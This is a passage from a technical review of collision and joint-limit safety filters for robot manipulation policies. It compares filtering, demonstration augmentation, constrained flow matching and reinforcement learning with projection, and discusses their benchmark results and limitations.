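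On SafeLIBERO, the share of episodes completed without a collision rose from 47.19% with AEGIS to 49.69% with the route. That is a difference of eight episodes out of 320 (ten for each of 32 scenes), which could easily be chance. The rate rose from 41.25% to 55.00% in the Object suite but fell from 73.75% to 67.50% in the Goal suite. The route addresses a weakness of barrier filters, but the experiment doesn't show that it improves results overall.

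Constrained flow matching also plans ahead, but corrects the chunk while the policy is still generating it. Like route-guided repair, it acts on end-effector motion and covers only hand collisions. English and colleagues suggest that it helps most in long tasks because the arm passes the same obstacles repeatedly, and each late correction by a single-step filter pushes the policy farther from its training data. When the arm had to put two grocery items in a basket with an obstacle in its path, it succeeded in 90% of episodes with their method and 48% with AEGIS.

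The method did worse in some scenes. When the arm had to pick up a bowl between a plate and a small dish, the obstacle forced its joints into unusual postures, and the success rate at Level II was 70%, compared with 88% for AEGIS. Episodes also took longer, averaging 300 steps instead of 262. English and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the policy, which sometimes output almost no motion when its camera images were uninformative.

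### Demonstrations that prepare for corrections

InteR-VLA, a method from Huang and colleagues, changes the demonstrations to cover more states, rather than keeping the robot in states they already cover. It leaves the filter unchanged. They tested it on a real Franka arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The policies output hand displacements, and the filter followed the AEGIS design.

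All policies for a task started with the same 50 ordinary demonstrations. The researchers then added 150 more of one kind. For the nominal policies, these were again direct motions. For the "varied" policies, the demonstrator took curved paths or swung to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way. For the "avoidance" policies, the demonstrator went over or around an obstacle. Each figure below is the share of 20 runs that completed the task without a collision:

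| Task and model | Nominal, no filter | Nominal, with filter | Varied, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The improvement from 0% to 90% overstates the effect of the demonstrations, because the nominal policies had learned only the direct path, which the obstacle blocked. A fairer baseline is the nominal policy with the filter, which succeeded in 5% to 40% of runs. The gain is still large, although with 20 runs a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 68%.

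Adding a filter also made the nominal π0.5 policies complete their tasks less often. Without it, they completed the sponge task in 30% of runs and the drawer task in 45%, and collided every time. With it, they never collided but completed each task in only 5% of runs.

Policies trained on better demonstrations still needed the filter. Without it, the π0.5 policy trained on varied motions avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The benefit of better demonstrations partly carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations for the sponge and 100 direct ones for the drawer closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

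Huang and colleagues support the approach with a short proof. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_S the distribution the robot meets with the filter on, and p_ν the distribution in the added demonstrations. If p_ν is closer to p_S than p₀ is, then adding the new data brings the training distribution closer to p_S. The proof is correct, but it treats p_S as fixed, whereas a retrained policy moves differently and the filter will therefore push it into different states. The proof also doesn't establish how much closer the data must be for the task to succeed, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

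FailBank, a method by Cui, Liu and colleagues, uses a safety filter to generate training data. The policy controls the simulated arm while a barrier filter records its corrections without applying them. Software selects the useful corrections, adds uncorrected actions from successful episodes, and fine-tunes the policy on both. The new policy runs without a filter. On the ten VLA-Arena tasks, FailBank raised the average success rate of π0.5 to 74.5% and lowered its penalty for unwanted contact from 47.76 to 30.76. AEGIS had a slightly lower penalty of 29.01, but a far lower success rate. Fine-tuning thus gave a much better balance of success and contact than filtering, but nothing prevents the new policy from making an unsafe motion.

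### Limits built into the policy

ActSafeGuard enforces limits inside a flow-matching policy, during both training and use. If x is the current version of the chunk and d the policy's next update to it, each linear limit has the form a_i · x ≤ b_i. The software computes how far the update can go before it meets the nearest limit:

s = min{1, min over i of (b_i − a_i · x)/(a_i · d)}

The inner minimum covers only the limits that the update d moves the chunk towards. The chunk then changes by s·d instead of d, so a chunk that starts within the limits stays within them. For example, if one joint angle is 0.1 rad below its limit and the update would raise it by 0.25 rad, s is 0.4.

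Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with two six-joint arms. The policies output absolute joint positions, and the limits restricted each joint's position and its change per time step. The researchers set these limits from the smallest and largest values in the training data. Even so, the unconstrained π0.5 policy satisfied them in only 48% of steps, and another model, Fast-WAM, in 20%. All the constrained versions satisfied them in every step. Their average success over four tasks was as follows:

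| Method | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 75.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection at run time | 76.25% | 75.50% |
| Clipping the finished chunk | 76.75% | 81.75% |
| ActSafeGuard | 81.50% | 83.00% |

ActSafeGuard did best among the constrained methods, but simple clipping reduced task performance little or not at all. Clipping probably did so little harm because every demonstration lay within the limits, so it moved actions back towards the training data. A filter that pushes an arm around an obstacle moves actions away from that data.

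How the limits enter training matters more in some tasks than in others. In one test, the researchers kept the scaling but stopped the training signal from passing through the factor s. Success fell from 98% to 3% at placing a shoe with both kinds of limit, but from 97% to 95% at placing a cup with position limits only.

Box limits on joints are much easier to build in than collision limits. A joint's range is two fixed numbers, and a limit on its change per step is linear in the joint positions. A forearm's distance from a post is a nonlinear function of several joint angles, and that function changes whenever the post moves. Training with collision limits would also require recording where the obstacles were in every demonstration. Ma and colleagues specify all their limits by hand.

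One small test on a real arm used a spatial limit. The policy's actions were hand coordinates, and the hand had to stay in an L-shaped corridor while guiding a ball along a track. The policy succeeded in all five runs with the limit and in four of five without it. The corridor constrained only the hand and did not move, so the test doesn't show that the method can protect a whole arm among changing obstacles.

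### Training with the filter on

In reinforcement learning, the filter can run during training, so the policy learns from the motions the robot actually makes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not lower the best achievable performance. They assume a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the system into a state from which safety is no longer certain.

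A perfect filter leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any policy behaves safely once its actions pass through the filter, so no policy can earn more with the filter than the best safe policy does. The highest reward achievable with the filter is therefore the highest that any safe policy can earn.

The theorem doesn't apply to a policy trained without the filter, and it covers only the result of ideal learning, not how quickly an algorithm reaches it. Practical filters are also stricter than a perfect one. For example, if an ideal velocity-controlled joint is 0.1 rad from its stop and receives a command every 50 ms, a perfect filter would allow up to 2 rad/s, which would take the joint exactly to the stop in one step. A barrier with a gain of 10 would allow only 1 rad/s.

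Projection can slow learning because it can turn different actions into the same one. Suppose a filter caps a joint at 1 rad/s and the best speed for the task is 0.6 rad/s. Outputs of 1.2, 2 and 2.6 rad/s all become 1 rad/s and earn the same reward, so the policy gets no signal that a lower output would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of training with projection.

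One way to train a policy with a filter is to treat the filter as part of the environment. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward for each of the policy's outputs, and training adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the predicted reward. A perfect critic would predict the same reward for every output between 1 and 2.6 rad/s, so it would give the policy no direction to move in within that range. A real critic is approximate, and its errors can make the predictions differ enough for the policy to keep learning.

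The other way treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiates through it. With one active linear limit, the derivative of the safe action with respect to the policy's output is

I − nnᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the limit. This matrix removes any change in the direction of n, so the training signal in that direction is exactly zero, however good or bad the critic is.

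Markgraf and colleagues prove that training with the safety filter as part of the environment has the same optimum as training with it as part of the policy, and that for some algorithms with randomized policies the updates are also identical. In experiments with deterministic policies, the two versions performed about equally on a pendulum. On a simulated quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management task, training was more successful with the filter in the environment, because several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

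The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every correction:

w‖u − u_safe‖²

With w = 1, the penalty is now 1 point for an output of 2 rad/s and 0.04 for an output of 1.2 rad/s, so training again pushes the policy toward lower speeds. For the version with the filter in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues either added the penalty directly to the training objective or trained another critic to predict future penalties. With the better of the two, this version matched or outperformed the one with the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. None of the tests involved a robot arm.

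Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a quadrotor policy with a predictive filter in the environment. They penalized it for actions the filter corrected and started each episode only from states for which the filter could find a safe plan. Together, filtering and safe starts prevented violations during training. The changes also sped up learning, improved final performance with the filter on and reduced chattering. On a real Crazyflie drone, a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly than one trained without it, which tracked its reference path poorly once the filter was on.

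Kiemel and Kröger's simulated robots also reached more targets when the filter had been on during training. But a policy trained this way may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it.
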